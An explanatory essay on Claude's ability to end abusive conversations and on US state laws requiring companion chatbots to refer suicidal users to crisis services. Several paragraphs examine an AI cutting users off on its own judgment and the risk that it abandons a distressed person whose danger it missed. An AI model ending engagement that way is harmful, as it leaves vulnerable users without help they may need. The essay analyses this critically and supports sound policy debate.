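*Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that in August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end some abusive conversations, as part of exploratory work on the possible welfare of AI models. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations*, this is a last resort for persistent abuse or harmful requests, after several attempts at redirection have failed. Here "redirection" seems to mean steering the user towards a more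 productive conversation, not necessarily towards outside help.

An important exception, also reported in Tom's Guide's *Claude AI can now terminate a conversation*, is that Claude should not end a conversation when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. "Might" rightly extends the exception to cases where Claude is unsure, but "imminent" limits it to more serious danger and leaves out someone who is suffering badly with no immediate plan.

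The exception also works only if Claude notices the risk. A distressed user who has been abusive for an hour without mentioning suicide may look like any other abusive user, and someone who has given up on help might well reject several attempts to change the conversation. Claude could reduce the chance of missing the risk by asking once about the user's safety before it ends a conversation. Asking would do little harm, while leaving without asking could mean abandoning someone in danger.

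In October 2026, Anthropic also announced a rule, effective 12 November, against "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that the rule applies only in extreme cases, where a user is repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". The rule exempts ordinary frustration and pushback, so the irritated reply about hotlines would not break it. It also exempts dark creative themes, which should protect the novelist.

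*Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) reports that ending conversations remains the main way to enforce the rule, and the wording does not explicitly mention bans. The exception for users at imminent risk presumably still applies, because the tool is the same. A user who insults Claude for hours because they are desperate and have nobody else to shout at would be a difficult case, since a model might not see a purpose in the behaviour even though it has a cause.

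Such cases may be very rare, since Anthropic expected the vast majority of users never to see Claude end a conversation. But Goa notes that Anthropic has not published how often this happens, so outsiders can't tell how many of the people Claude cut off were in distress.

### What the law requires after a disclosure

Twelve American states have laws on companion chatbots, and all 12 require companies to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis or mental health services, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

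California's definition of "companion chatbot" covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) observes that such a definition may capture general assistants and tutors even if companionship is not their main purpose. Oregon's definition is narrower and requires features such as remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about emotional topics.

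Gluck compares the laws in California, Oregon and Washington, and Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) summarises New York's. They differ in what they require once someone has disclosed suicidal thoughts:

| State | In force from | Main duties after a disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 5 November 2025 | Refer the user to crisis services |
| California | 1 January 2026 | Notify the user of crisis services, such as a hotline or text line |
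| Oregon | 1 January 2027 | Give the contact details and a link for 988, or optionally a youth line if the user is under 25, and intervene further if the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts |
| Washington | 1 January 2027 | Refer the user to crisis services, and take reasonable measures against content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it |

None of these duties depends on whether the user is sincere. California's law applies if a user "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm", so someone who invents suicidal thoughts to soften a refusal must get the same referral as someone who means it. This makes sense for a response that has so little downside. The rule also means a company can't defend a missing referral just by saying the user seemed manipulative.

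However, relying on what a user expresses leaves a gap. The user in the opening example mentioned an awful month, poor sleep and a medicine, but not suicide. A cautious company would ask about safety, but whether these laws would require that may depend on what counts as an indirect expression of suicidal thoughts.

Most of the 12 laws also give little guidance on what to do when a referral fails. Tobey and colleagues found that only Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require procedures for escalating repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon's law directs companies to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the chatbot provides "additional intervention". Gluck points out that the law doesn't define that intervention. Asking what stopped the user from calling a hotline might qualify, but repeating the number could be hard to defend as additional, since the user already has it.

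Even in Oregon, this duty depends on whether the user continues to express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The duty might not apply to a user who refuses the hotline and then stops talking about suicide, although refusing help doesn't show that the danger has passed.

California has gone further for minors with a law named after Adam Raine, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that a company must alert parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and could be liable if it fails to act. According to the CalMatters (2026) legislative summary, from July 2027 companies must also assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and submit to independent safety audits. Children who suffer actual harm from a violation, or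 their parents, can sue.

An alert to parents can help in ways that a referral can't, because a parent can lock away medicines and stay with the child. A mistaken alert also does more harm than a mistaken referral, and an alert may be dangerous if the parent is part of the problem. A teenager who knows about the alert might hide suicidal thoughts or invent a harmless reason for a question. These risks don't make the law a mistake, but its effects will depend partly on how many teenagers stop disclosing suicidal thoughts and how many parents respond well.

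From July 2027, California will require companies to report annually to its Office of Suicide Prevention how often they refer users to crisis services. Oregon and Washington require companies to publish the number. The count will rise if a chatbot recognises more people in danger, but also if it refers more novelists who are not in danger. To distinguish these cases, a regulator would need to examine samples of conversations with and without referrals, and check how often the chatbot asked about safety and how it responded to the answer.
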